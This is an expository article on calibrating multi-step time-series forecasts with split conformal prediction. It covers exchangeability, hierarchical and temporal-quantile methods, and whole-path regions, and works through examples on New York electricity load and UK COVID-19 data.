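# Calibrating forecasts of future sequences on held-out data: the calibration split and exchangeability

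## Forecasting a sequence and calibrating it on held-out data

A sequence forecast gives values for several future time steps at once, such as the next 24 hours of electricity load or the next ten days of case counts. Anyone acting on such a forecast needs to know how far off it may be. Calibration on held-out data estimates this by measuring the forecaster's errors on past cases that were not used to fit it, then using those errors to set the width of the margin around the next forecast. The best-known procedure of this kind, split conformal prediction, has a guarantee that holds for any forecaster and any data distribution, provided the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Observations collected over time usually violate this condition, which causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

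Every morning the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's power grid, publishes a forecast of the electricity load in each hour of the following day, and later it publishes the load it actually served. The forecast origin is the time at which a forecaster makes a forecast. The horizon (h, running up to H) is the number of steps ahead, and the path is the values at all H horizons together. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, put 90% intervals around the New York forecasts. They set the interval for each hour of the day from the operator's percentage errors at that hour over the preceding years. They settled the design on data from 2005 to 2013, then ran it once on the 111,010 hours from January 2014 to August 2026. When they used two years of errors, the intervals contained the actual load in 89.5% of those hours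 and had an average width of 5.81% of the forecast, or 1,017 megawatts. Coverage varied by year and was 83.3% in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019.

### What a calibrated forecast is

A forecast is calibrated, in the usage of Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2025), in *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems*, when it agrees statistically with what then happens. An event with a forecast probability of 30% should occur on 30% of such occasions. An interval with a stated 90% should contain the outcome 90% of the time, and the probability that it does so is its coverage. Write α for the share of misses the user accepts, the miscoverage level. The target coverage is then 1 − α, and the usual requirement on an interval C for an outcome Y is

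P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls this marginal coverage, because the probability averages over both the calibration data and the new case. Intervals that are too narrow in every heatwave and too wide in every mild spell may still reach 90% coverage overall. The 89.5% from New York is instead long-run coverage, the share of successive forecasts in one record that covered the outcome. It need not equal the coverage probability for any single forecast in that record.

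Some forecasters give a whole distribution for each future value instead of one interval, and calibration then has to hold at every level. The load should fall below the forecast's 5% quantile 5% of the time, below its median half the time, and below its 95% quantile 95% of the time. Statisticians check all the levels together by computing the probability integral transform F(Y) for each outcome Y, where F is the distribution function forecast for that outcome. If F is continuous, these values should be uniform between 0 and 1. If a histogram of them piles up at both ends, the forecast distributions are too narrow.

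Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, regard even this as a fairly weak requirement, since it too is an average over all occasions. The strongest version they set out is auto-calibration, which requires that outcomes follow the distribution F on the occasions when the forecast is F. Even a forecast that meets this requirement may not be useful. If load had no trend, a forecaster who issued the same historical distribution every day would pass all of these tests and tell the grid operator nothing about tomorrow. Width therefore matters too, and the New York intervals do well on it. Zhai and colleagues computed, after the fact, the interval that would have covered 90% of the test errors. Its average width was 5.91% of the forecast, within 2% of the width of the calibrated intervals, which were made without hindsight.

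### Split conformal prediction

A forecaster's errors on its training data are too small to calibrate its forecasts, because fitting adjusts it to match that data, including noise that will not recur. In the extreme case, a forecaster that reproduces its training data perfectly has training errors of zero. The interval built from them has zero width, and for a continuous quantity it practically never contains the outcome. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) expect intervals built from training errors to fall short of their target coverage in ordinary practice. They also prove that at any sample size large enough to give a finite interval, there is some distribution and some fitting algorithm for which the coverage is exactly zero.

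Split conformal prediction avoids the problem by holding data back:

1. Divide the past data into two parts. Fit the forecaster on one, the training set, and leave the other, the calibration set, out of the fitting altogether.
2. Forecast each case in the calibration set and compute its score, a single number that is larger the worse the forecast fitted what happened. The simplest score is the absolute error |y − ŷ|. (The literature says "nonconformity score".)
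3. Sort the m scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
4. Report every value whose score against the new forecast ŷ would be at most q. With absolute errors this is the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose the calibration set holds 19 past forecasts for the hour beginning at 4 p.m., with these invented absolute errors in megawatts: 15, 30, 50, 70, 85, 110, 130, 150, 175, 200, 230, 255, 290, 320, 365, 410, 450, 510, 780. With m = 19 and α = 0.1, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, 510. If tomorrow's forecast for that hour is 17,500 megawatts, the 90% interval runs from 16,990 to 18,010. The interval would be the same if the largest error were any other value above 510, such as 5,000 megawatts.

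If the nineteen scores and the new one are exchangeable and distinct, this interval covers with probability exactly k/(m + 1) = 18/20, because the new score is equally likely to take any of the twenty places in the order (the next section gives the proof). The "+ 1" in the rule counts the new case and matters most when m is small. With ten scores, the ninth smallest would cover with probability 9/11, about 82%, whereas the rule uses the tenth, which covers with probability 10/11, about 91%. Rounding can raise coverage above the target, but by no more than 1/(m + 1) when the scores are distinct. In a simulation with 128 exchangeable scores, Zhai and colleagues found coverage in agreement with the exact value, 117/129 or 90.7%.

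With too few scores, the rule gives no usable interval. For eight scores and 90% coverage, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth smallest score, so by convention q is infinite and the interval is the whole real line. The new error exceeds all eight old ones with probability 1/9, about 11%, so even an interval as wide as the largest old error would miss more than the allowed 10% of the time. A finite interval needs m ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 9 scores for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A larger calibration set leaves less data for fitting, though, and a poorer fit makes the intervals wider.

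The choice of score changes the shape of the prediction region but not the coverage guarantee. Absolute errors give intervals of the same width everywhere. Dividing each error by an estimate of how variable the outcome is under those conditions gives intervals that widen when the outcome is hard to predict. Another common score starts from a forecast band between two estimated quantiles and measures how far the outcome fell outside it, with a negative sign if it fell inside. The procedure can therefore shrink a band that is too wide as well as widen one that is too narrow. A more flexible score does not always give narrower intervals. In New York, Zhai and colleagues compared a quantile version, whose width could vary with the season and the forecast load, with a simpler one that used one percentage margin for each hour. Both covered 89.5% of the hours, but the quantile version's intervals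 were slightly wider, at 5.86% of the forecast against 5.81%.

None of these steps requires access to the forecaster's internal workings. *conformalForecast* (2026), which presents an R package for sequential calibration, uses electricity price forecasts from the Australian Energy Market Operator as its worked example. The forecasts come from outside the package and have no intervals, but past forecasts and prices are enough to construct the intervals.

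Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the earliest form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders published another in 1999. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the general theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

The same held-out errors can give a full distribution. Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions*, describe this as running the conformal step at all levels at once. The user keeps the sign of each error, adds each one to the new forecast, and gives each resulting value a probability of 1/(m + 1). With nineteen errors, each value gets 5%, and the remaining 5% is placed at plus and minus infinity to cover outcomes beyond anything in the calibration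 set. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019), in *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions*, worked out the split version and its guarantee. Strictly, the output is a band between two distribution functions that are at most 1/(m + 1) apart except at the values themselves. Under exchangeability, this band contains a calibrated distribution. The user can read off an interval at any level instead of fixing α in advance.

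### One hour or the whole day

So far each interval has concerned a single hour. Horizon-wise coverage is the probability that the region for one given horizon contains the value at that horizon. Path coverage is the probability that all H values fall inside their regions together:

P(Y₁ ∈ C₁, …, Y_H ∈ C_H) ≥ 1 − α.

The choice between the two depends on the decision the user has to make. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manufacturer who monitors a furnace and wants an alarm whenever the temperature leaves its expected range. Intervals for each minute are enough for this. Engineers who plan maintenance on a computing cluster need a band that will contain processor load throughout the next 24 hours, because a single breach would disrupt the plan.

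Coverage of the whole path can be much lower than coverage of each hour. If 24 hourly intervals each cover with probability 0.9, there are 2.4 misses a day on average. If misses in different hours are independent, all 24 intervals hold with probability 0.9²⁴, about 8%. Real errors are seldom independent, because a forecast that is too low at three in the afternoon is usually too low at four. Misses then cluster on the same days, and more days have none. In the limit where all 24 intervals hold or fail together, path coverage rises to 90%. It can also be lower than 8%, down to zero if the misses are spread so that every day has at least one. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that separate distributions for each step cannot determine the probability of an event that involves the whole path. A user who needs the path covered has to calibrate for the path, for instance with one score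 for each past path instead of one for each hour. A later section describes ways to do this.

### Many sequences or one long series

In some fields, the data consist of many separate sequences. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) gives the example of a hospital's electronic records, in which each patient contributes one series. Readings within a patient are strongly related, but the patients may well be exchangeable. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) adds traffic data and recommender systems as examples. With such data, the user can hold out whole sequences and compute one score from each, so m is the number of held-out sequences, however many readings each contains. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting methods, includes a procedure of this kind,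 which divides the series into training and calibration groups.

New York's load is the other form, one long series, so the calibration errors can come only from its earlier part. As Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, a patient's number is only a label, and shuffling the labels changes nothing. The date of an observation, however, carries information because neighbouring days resemble each other and the distribution may drift over the years. *JANET* (2024), a method for regions that cover a whole path, therefore has an exact guarantee for independent series and an approximate one for a single series.

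With a single series, someone has to choose which past errors go into the calibration set. Zhai and colleagues dropped every error from before 2005, because the median error shifted by about 2.5 percentage points in January of that year. They treated each of the 24 hours of the day separately. They also ended the calibration block two days before the target day, because the day in between is not yet over when the operator posts its forecast. These are sensible decisions, but coverage still fell to 83.3% in 2016. The quantile rule takes the m scores as given, so it does not determine which past errors can stand in for future ones.

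## Exchangeability and what counts as one observation

The quantile rule in split conformal prediction works because the new score has no special place among the calibration scores. Exchangeability is the precise version of this condition. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of 1, …, n, (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ). Angelopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent condition for distinct real numbers that is easier to work with. If we know which n values occurred but not their order, every ordering of them is equally likely.

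### The proof of the coverage guarantee

Let S₁, …, Sₘ be the calibration scores and Sₘ₊₁ the score of the new case, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal. As before, the threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score, so the region covers the outcome exactly when Sₘ₊₁ ≤ q.

1. The scores are exchangeable. Neither the calibration cases nor the new case had any part in fitting the forecaster, so one fixed function turns each of these m + 1 cases into a score. Reordering the cases reorders the scores in the same way. If the cases are exchangeable, so are their scores.
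2. The new score is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to m + 1 among all the scores, so each rank has probability 1/(m + 1).
3. If S_m+1 ≤ q, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, and its rank is k or lower. If S_m+1 > q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and its rank is k + 1 or higher. Coverage and "rank at most k" are thus the same event.
4. Adding up k ranks gives a coverage probability of k/(m + 1), which is at least 1 − α because the rule rounds (m + 1)(1 − α) up to get k.

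Ties can only raise the probability, so the lower bound still holds when they occur. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* has a compact version of the proof that adds infinity to the list of calibration scores as a placeholder for the score not yet observed.

The whole argument relies on step 2. In a time series, the new score always comes last, and whether it is as likely as any other to be the largest depends on how the scores relate to one another.

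### Independence and stationarity

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two variables that each take the value 0 or 1, where (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8. The variables are dependent, since the second value differs from the first with probability 3/4, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

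In forecasting, this kind of dependence usually comes from a shared cause. Let Zᵢ = μ + εᵢ, where μ is a single random mean common to all the series and the εᵢ are independent noise. Any two series are correlated because both contain μ, but the correlation is the same for every pair and the order does not matter. De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence has a similar structure, in which a distribution is drawn at random and all the observations are drawn independently from it. The theorem can fail for finite sequences, such as the pair of zeros and ones above, because its values are negatively correlated and a random mixture of independent draws never produces negative correlation.

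A shared mean μ does not invalidate calibration. Given μ, the scores are independent draws from one distribution, so the rank argument applies. Coverage therefore holds for each value of μ, as long as the calibration cases and the new case share it.

Stationarity, unlike exchangeability, lets the order of values matter. It requires only that any stretch of the series has the same joint distribution wherever it begins. For example, in the stationary autoregression Zₜ = 0.9 Zₜ₋₁ + εₜ with independent normal noise, neighbouring values have correlation 0.9, values two steps apart 0.81, and values ten steps apart about 0.35. Exchangeable values would have the same correlation at every distance. Here, swapping the second and third values lowers the correlation between the first two positions from 0.9 to 0.81, which changes the joint distribution.

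Three consecutive values are enough to show the effect on ranks. If they were exchangeable, each would be the largest with probability 1/3. In this autoregression, the middle value is the largest with probability 0.26, and the first and last with probability 0.37 each. Values drift slowly, so the extremes of a short stretch tend to fall at its ends, and a forecaster always predicts the last value. If the larger of the first two values is used as an upper limit for the third, the third exceeds it 37% of the time, compared with 33% under exchangeability. A later section covers how fast this loss of coverage shrinks as the calibration set grows.

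### Forecasters with memory

The rank argument needs exchangeable scores, and whether the scores are exchangeable depends on the forecaster as well as the data. In the autoregression above, a forecaster that predicts 0.9 Zₜ₋₁ has error εₜ. These errors are independent, so the scores are exchangeable even though the data are not. If a forecaster captures most of the dependence in a series, its errors are close to exchangeable.

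Exchangeable data can also produce scores that are not exchangeable. Suppose the data are independent and identically distributed, and the forecaster predicts that each value will equal the previous one. Its score is Sᵢ = |Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁|. An unusually high Zᵢ makes both Sᵢ and Sᵢ₊₁ large, because both scores contain it. If the data are normal, the squares of neighbouring scores have correlation 0.25, while scores further apart are independent, so reordering the scores changes their joint distribution.

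Almost every time-series forecaster uses recent values, and Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, point out that the standard conformal guarantees do not cover such forecasters even when the data are exchangeable. For independent, identically distributed data, they show that if the forecaster was trained on separate data and uses the previous L observations, coverage is at least 1 − α − L/(n − L + 1), where n is the number of calibration observations. Under this bound, a forecaster that looks back over one week of hourly data (L = 168) and has a year of hours for calibration (n = 8,760) loses at most two percentage points of coverage.

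### Points, windows and whole series

A user with many series can avoid both problems by changing what counts as one observation. An observation can be a single time point, a window (a stretch of past values and the H values that follow it) or a whole series. Time points within a series are rarely exchangeable, for the reasons just given, but whole series may be, as with the hospital patients in the previous section. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) defines series as exchangeable if, for any finite choice of times, the lists of values that the different series take at those times are exchangeable.

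If each patient contributes one score, such as the absolute error on the third day after admission, the rank argument applies across patients. Memory in the forecaster no longer matters, because the same function computes every patient's score and uses only that patient's own past. The score can even include the patient's earlier errors. A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence*, divides each error by the average of that patient's previous errors, and the guarantee across patients still holds exactly.

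Training and calibration data must be split by the same unit. Suppose each patient's readings vary normally around a personal level, the levels vary normally between patients, and both standard deviations are 1. If a user shuffles all the readings and splits them by time point, nearly every patient will have readings in both parts. A flexible forecaster then learns each patient's level, its calibration errors have standard deviation 1, and the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.64. For a new patient, the forecaster can use only the average level, so the errors have standard deviation √2 and the interval covers the reading with probability 0.76. Splitting by patient would have made the calibration errors as large as the errors on new patients, and the interval would have been wide enough for 90% coverage.

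### Coverage across series and coverage over time

With whole series as the unit, the guarantee concerns a newly drawn series. Lin and colleagues call an interval cross-sectionally valid if, at each time t,

P(Yₜ ∈ Cₜ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability averages over the draw of the new series. Someone caring for one particular patient wants more than this. Suppose the intervals always cover nine patients in ten and never cover the tenth. They are cross-sectionally valid at 90%, and useless for the tenth patient. Lin and colleagues therefore define a second property. An interval is longitudinally valid if, for almost every series, there is a time T₀ after which

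P(Yₜ ∈ Cₜ | the series up to t − 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The companion paper proves that no method can have this second property for every distribution of continuous data unless its intervals are infinitely wide on average. For any patient, we can change the distribution of outcomes only for patients with extremely similar histories, spreading those outcomes over an enormous range. So few patients have such histories that the calibration set will almost certainly look the same as before. A method that has the property for both distributions must therefore give these patients very wide intervals under both, and the range can be as large as we like.

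What remains possible is to improve coverage over time without a full guarantee. Ordinary split conformal prediction uses the same quantile of the calibration scores for every series. Temporal quantile adjustment, the method of Lin and colleagues, changes the quantile for each series according to its errors so far. The version called TQA-B first predicts how large a series' next error will be relative to those of other series. It takes a weighted average of the series' past absolute errors, in which each step back in time counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, and finds the rank of this average among all the series, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a target of 90%, a series ranked at 0.98 gets the 98% quantile instead of the 90% quantile. Series ranked below 0.9 pay for this with slightly narrower intervals, so that the adjustments average to zero. A series ranked at 0.5 gets roughly the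 89.5% quantile. (In the experiments, Lin and colleagues shrink the adjustments a little to keep every interval finite.)

Cross-sectional coverage stays at 90% or more if past errors carry no information about the next one, but falls by about 1.2 percentage points with 100 calibration series if past errors are as misleading as possible. A second version, TQA-E, sets the level without using the other series. It moves to a higher quantile after each miss and a slightly lower one after each success, and its intervals can be infinitely wide.

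Lin and colleagues tested both versions with the same type of neural network forecaster on five datasets. They repeated each experiment 50 times and measured coverage over the last 20 time steps, with a target of 90%. They reported average coverage and the coverage of the 10% of test series that each method covered worst.

| Data | Average coverage, split conformal | Worst tenth, split conformal | Worst tenth, TQA-B | Worst tenth, TQA-E |
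|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 90.1% | 62% | 72% | 81% |
| Insurance claims | 90.2% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| UK COVID-19 cases | 90.3% | 64% | 70% | 82% |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | 89.9% | 64% | 71% | 79% |
| Electricity load, days split at random | 89.9% | 69% | 75% | 82% |
| Electricity load, days split by date | 88.6% | 58% | 69% | 82% |

A fair benchmark for coverage in the worst tenth of series is about 77%, because that is what they would average over 20 steps even if every interval covered with probability 0.9 and misses were independent. Split conformal prediction falls 8 to 19 points short of this, which means that misses concentrate in particular series. TQA-B recovers between two fifths and three quarters of the shortfall on most of these datasets, with intervals that are hardly wider. On the COVID-19 data, its average width divided by coverage was 0.831, against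 0.826 for split conformal prediction. TQA-E exceeds 77% on every dataset, but partly by producing infinite intervals. When Lin and colleagues counted each of those as twice the widest finite interval, TQA-E's ratio of width to coverage on the COVID-19 data was 1.167.

### Several windows from each series

Using every window from a long series as a separate score can set the threshold too low when windows from the same series have similar scores. Suppose a hospital has five calibration patients with 100 windows each. For 90% coverage, the usual rule takes the 451st smallest of the 500 scores as its threshold. If windows from the same patient have almost the same score, because some patients are harder to predict than others, that threshold comes from the hardest of the five patients. A new patient is harder than all five with probability 1/6, so coverage is about 83%. The 500 scores contain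 little more information than five would, and with five exchangeable scores the rule would have given an infinite interval. Patients who stay longer also contribute more windows, so if they are sicker, they pull the threshold towards their own errors.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, solve both problems by giving each series the same total weight. With K calibration series, of which series k has N_k scores, hierarchical conformal prediction puts probability 1/((K + 1)N_k) on each score and the remaining 1/(K + 1) on infinity. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of this distribution. The method assumes hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that the series are exchangeable with one another and so are the observations within each series. Under this assumption, the new score behaves like a random score from a randomly chosen one of the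 K + 1 series. The new series' scores are unknown, so its whole share goes to infinity, the least favourable value. Coverage is at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1) if no two scores are equal. A 90% interval is finite only if K is at least 9, however many windows each series has.

A simpler remedy is to pick one observation at random from each group and apply the ordinary rule. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) proposed this in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, along with a version that combines the results of many repeated draws. Lee and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with a target of 80%. With ten calibration groups of two observations each, the hierarchical method covered 85.5% of new cases, while the single draw covered 81.8% with narrower intervals. Averaging the groups' score distributions without the share at infinity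 covered only 76.6%. With 50 groups of five, the hierarchical method covered 81.3% and the single draw 80.5%. Their average widths were almost identical, but the single draw's width varied more between trials because it discards four fifths of the calibration scores.

For time series, the weak point is the assumption that observations within a group are exchangeable. Unlike children in a classroom, the windows of a patient's stay have a fixed order, and errors on the first day may differ from errors on the tenth. If the user wants coverage for a window picked at random from the new patient's stay, shuffling the windows within each patient's stay makes the assumption hold. Forecasts at a fixed time, such as 24 hours after admission, need scores from that same time in the other patients' stays, which again leaves one score per series.

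*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a new group already has a few observations, which the original method has to ignore. The procedure picks an earlier group at random, treats the new group as if it had the same size, and uses the new group's early observations partly to improve the forecast and partly as calibration scores. It keeps the 1 − α guarantee but requires observations within a group to be independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that fits a patient's successive readings poorly.

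### 380 regions in one epidemic

Patients enter a hospital on different dates, but the series in many collections cover the same dates. A common test case is the daily number of COVID-19 cases in 380 local authorities of the United Kingdom. *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, by Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, used these data to test calibration across series. It kept to one country because lockdown policies and similar factors differ between countries and would make the series less alike. Lin and colleagues, in the companion paper, judge the original conformal calculation on these data incorrect, an issue that concerns intervals for the whole path. *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2022) later trained on 200 of the regions, calibrated on 100 and tested on 80. In *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025), each series runs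 from mid-September 2020 to mid-February 2021, and the forecaster uses 100 days to predict the next 50.

Daily case counts in an epidemic are far from stationary, and neighbouring regions infect one another, but neither fact threatens coverage in these experiments because the researchers choose the calibration and test regions at random from a fixed list. Sampling without replacement from such a list always gives exchangeable draws, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. The epidemic's course is a common shock, like the shared mean μ above, and it reaches calibration and test regions on the same dates. We should therefore expect coverage close to the 90.3% that Lin and colleagues measured for split conformal prediction, whatever course the epidemic took. Their result is good evidence that the calculation is correct but very weak evidence about forecasts of a future wave.

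A real forecaster at the end of December 2020 could not have repeated the experiment. To predict the next 50 days for one region, they would have needed calibration paths from other regions over those same 50 days, which had not happened yet. The most recent complete paths ran from roughly early November to late December. Errors on those paths came from a different phase of the epidemic, because England began its third national lockdown in early January 2021. The training data in the experiments have the same problem, because the model learns from the January outcomes of 200 regions before it predicts January in the others.

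A simple model shows how much coverage can fall when the calibration and test regions come from different periods. Each region's forecast error is μ + ε, where ε is the region's own normal noise with standard deviation 1. All regions in a period share the same μ, and a new μ is drawn for each period from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the calibration and test regions come from the same period and there are many of both, 90% intervals cover 90% of the test regions. If the test regions come from the next period, average coverage falls to about 85%. Coverage in a single period can be much lower. When μ is 0 in the calibration period and 2 in the test period, the intervals cover only 36% of regions, so 64% are missed in the same period.

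Adding regions does not help, because every region in the calibration period shares the same value of μ. In hierarchical conformal prediction terms, the groups here are periods, so 100 regions observed over the same 50 days are 100 observations from one group. A 90% interval with guaranteed coverage for a new period would need at least nine earlier periods exchangeable with it. By December 2020 the United Kingdom had been through two waves, one in spring and one in autumn.

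Calibrating on earlier dates does much less harm when there are many past periods. For the electricity data, Lin and colleagues treated each day as one series of 24 hours, so the 200 calibration days were 200 separate periods. When they split the days at random, split conformal prediction covered 89.9%. When they put training days first, calibration days next and test days last, as a real forecaster must, it covered 88.6%. The intervals were also wider, and their average width divided by coverage rose from 0.198 to 0.235, because the model could no longer train on days later than the ones it predicted.

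## One region for a whole future path

When the data are many exchangeable sequences, such as patients or simulated trajectories, each sequence supplies one full path of H errors. The errors within a path can depend on one another without invalidating the calibration. But calibrating each horizon separately at 90% usually fails to cover all H values at once in 90% of paths. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues tried this with recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step. They covered every value in 89.0% of paths for white blood cell counts two days ahead, but only 59.4% for brain recordings ten steps ahead and 55.5% for COVID-19 cases 50 days ahead. In *TRACE-CRC*, Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues (2026) forecast the next 20 states of a simulated radio channel. With a target of 90%, they calibrated each step separately on 300 paths and covered all 20 states in 71.0% of 700 new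 paths.

If the misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 12%, so the errors within a path largely move together. A good method keeps the region small in that case and is valid whether or not the errors move together.

### Dividing the error budget between horizons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each horizon an equal share of the misses the user accepts. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues use it in CF-RNN (conformal forecasting recurrent neural network). Write eₕ = |yₕ − ŷₕ| for the error at horizon h. For each h, the method sorts the m calibration errors at that horizon and takes

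qₕ = the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α/H)⌉.

The region is the set of intervals ŷₕ ± qₕ. By the rank argument, each interval misses with probability at most α/H. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(at least one horizon misses) ≤ H × α/H = α.

This holds however the errors at different horizons depend on one another. The argument applies to any forecaster that treats every sequence in the same way, although Stankevičiūtė and colleagues link their guarantee to networks that output all H values at once. The benchmark *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, for example, applies the same rule to forecasts from a separate ARIMA model (a classical linear forecaster) for each series.

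How much wider than necessary the correction makes the intervals depends on how the errors move together. With H = 24 and α = 0.1, each interval covers with probability 99.6%. If misses at different hours are independent, the whole path is covered with probability 90.5%, so the intervals are barely wider than necessary. If all 24 errors rise and fall together, path coverage is 99.6%, and plain 90% intervals would have been enough. For normal errors, the correction then gives intervals of ±2.87 standard deviations instead of ±1.64.

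The correction also needs many calibration sequences, because the threshold is finite only if m ≥ H/α − 1, which is 239 sequences for H = 24 and α = 0.1. With exactly that many, the threshold for each hour is the largest of the 239 errors, so a single unusual sequence can set the width. For the 50-day COVID-19 forecasts, the minimum is 499 sequences, but Stankevičiūtė and colleagues had only 100 for calibration. Their rule should have given infinite intervals, yet they report finite ones with an average width of 734 cases and path coverage of 89.7%. If they used the largest of the 100 errors at each horizon, the bound guarantees path coverage of only 1 − 50/101, about 50%. The finite intervals are consistent with Lin and colleagues' judgement that the calculation on these data was incorrect.

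### One score for each path

The alternative is to reduce each calibration path to a single score and apply the ordinary quantile rule to it. A natural choice is the largest scaled error over the horizons:

S = max(e₁/σ₁, …, e_H/σ_H),

where σₕ is a typical error size at horizon h. Let q be the k-th smallest of the m path scores, now with k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The region is the set of intervals ŷₕ ± qσₕ. All H values lie inside their intervals exactly when S ≤ q, so path coverage is k/(m + 1) if the scores are distinct, whatever the dependence between horizons. Nine sequences are enough for a finite 90% region, whether H is 3 or 24. The method also needs no model of the dependence. When the errors of a path rise and fall together, their maximum is little larger than any one of them, and the region is narrow.

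The scales determine the shape of the region. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, point out that without scales the region is far too wide at the first steps, because errors usually grow with the horizon and the last steps determine the maximum. *JANET* describes two remedies. One version, JANET\*, divides the errors by their standard deviation at each horizon, so the region's width at a given horizon is the same for every forecast. The other, called JANET, trains a second model to predict the size of the error from the recent history, so the region widens when that model predicts larger errors. For forecasters that generate many sample paths instead of a single forecast, Perez-Diaz and colleagues use the centre and spread of the samples at each step, which gives a history-dependent scale without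 a second model.

Whatever their form, the scales must come from data other than the calibration scores, normally the training part. Otherwise each calibration path helps set the scales used to score it, while the new path does not. As an extreme example, suppose there are 100 calibration paths with 24 independent horizons, and each horizon is scaled by its largest calibration error. At every horizon one path then has a scaled error of 1, and on average about 21 different paths have a score of 1. For 90% coverage the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is therefore also 1. A new path lies inside the region only if its error at every horizon is no larger than the largest of the 100 calibration errors. The probability of this is (100/101)²⁴, or about 79%, instead of the intended 90%.

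Training errors tend to be too small, but that matters less here than it did for the intervals themselves, because only the ratios of the scales between horizons affect the region. If all the scales are half what they should be, q doubles and the region stays the same. If the ratios are wrong, the region is wider than necessary at some horizons, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

Cleaveland and colleagues choose the ratios by optimisation. They split the held-out sequences in two, use the first part to find the weights 1/σₕ that minimise the threshold, and calibrate on the second part. The weights must add up to one, because otherwise setting them all to zero would give the smallest threshold. This objective minimises the harmonic mean of the widths rather than their average. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the narrowest intervals, so the method favours precision at the early horizons.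 They tested it on forecasts of pedestrians' paths and of a fighter jet's altitude, and obtained much smaller regions than with the Bonferroni correction.

### An example with three horizons

Suppose nine calibration sequences gave the errors below, in megawatts, and the training data gave scales of 10, 20 and 30 for the three horizons. The target coverage for the whole path is 70%, because nine sequences are too few for a 90% Bonferroni region.

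| Sequence | Error at h = 1 | Error at h = 2 | Error at h = 3 | Largest scaled error | Second-largest scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 | 27 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 33 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 13 | 28 | 36 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 11 | 24 | 48 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 21 | 44 | 57 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
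| 9 | 18 | 38 | 69 | 2.30 | 1.90 |

For Bonferroni, α/H = 0.3/3 = 0.1, so k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9 and the threshold at each horizon is the largest error at that horizon. The region is ±21, ±44 and ±69. With the largest scaled error as the score, k = ⌈10 × 0.7⌉ = 7. The seventh smallest score is 1.6, which gives ±16, ±32 and ±48. These intervals are 28% narrower in total and cover the whole path with probability exactly 70%. The Bonferroni region covers it with probability between 70% and 90%, depending on how often misses at different horizons occur on the same path.

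Without scaling, each sequence's path score is its largest raw error, which here always comes from the third horizon. The seventh smallest score is 48, so the interval would be ±48 at all three horizons, even at the first, where no error exceeded 21. The total width would be larger than Bonferroni's.

### Allowing a few misses

A user who can tolerate an occasional miss can have a smaller region. *JANET* replaces the largest scaled error with the K-th largest. If the K-th largest error is within the threshold, at most K − 1 values lie outside their intervals. The method therefore controls the K-familywise error rate,

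P(at least K of the H values lie outside their intervals) ≤ α.

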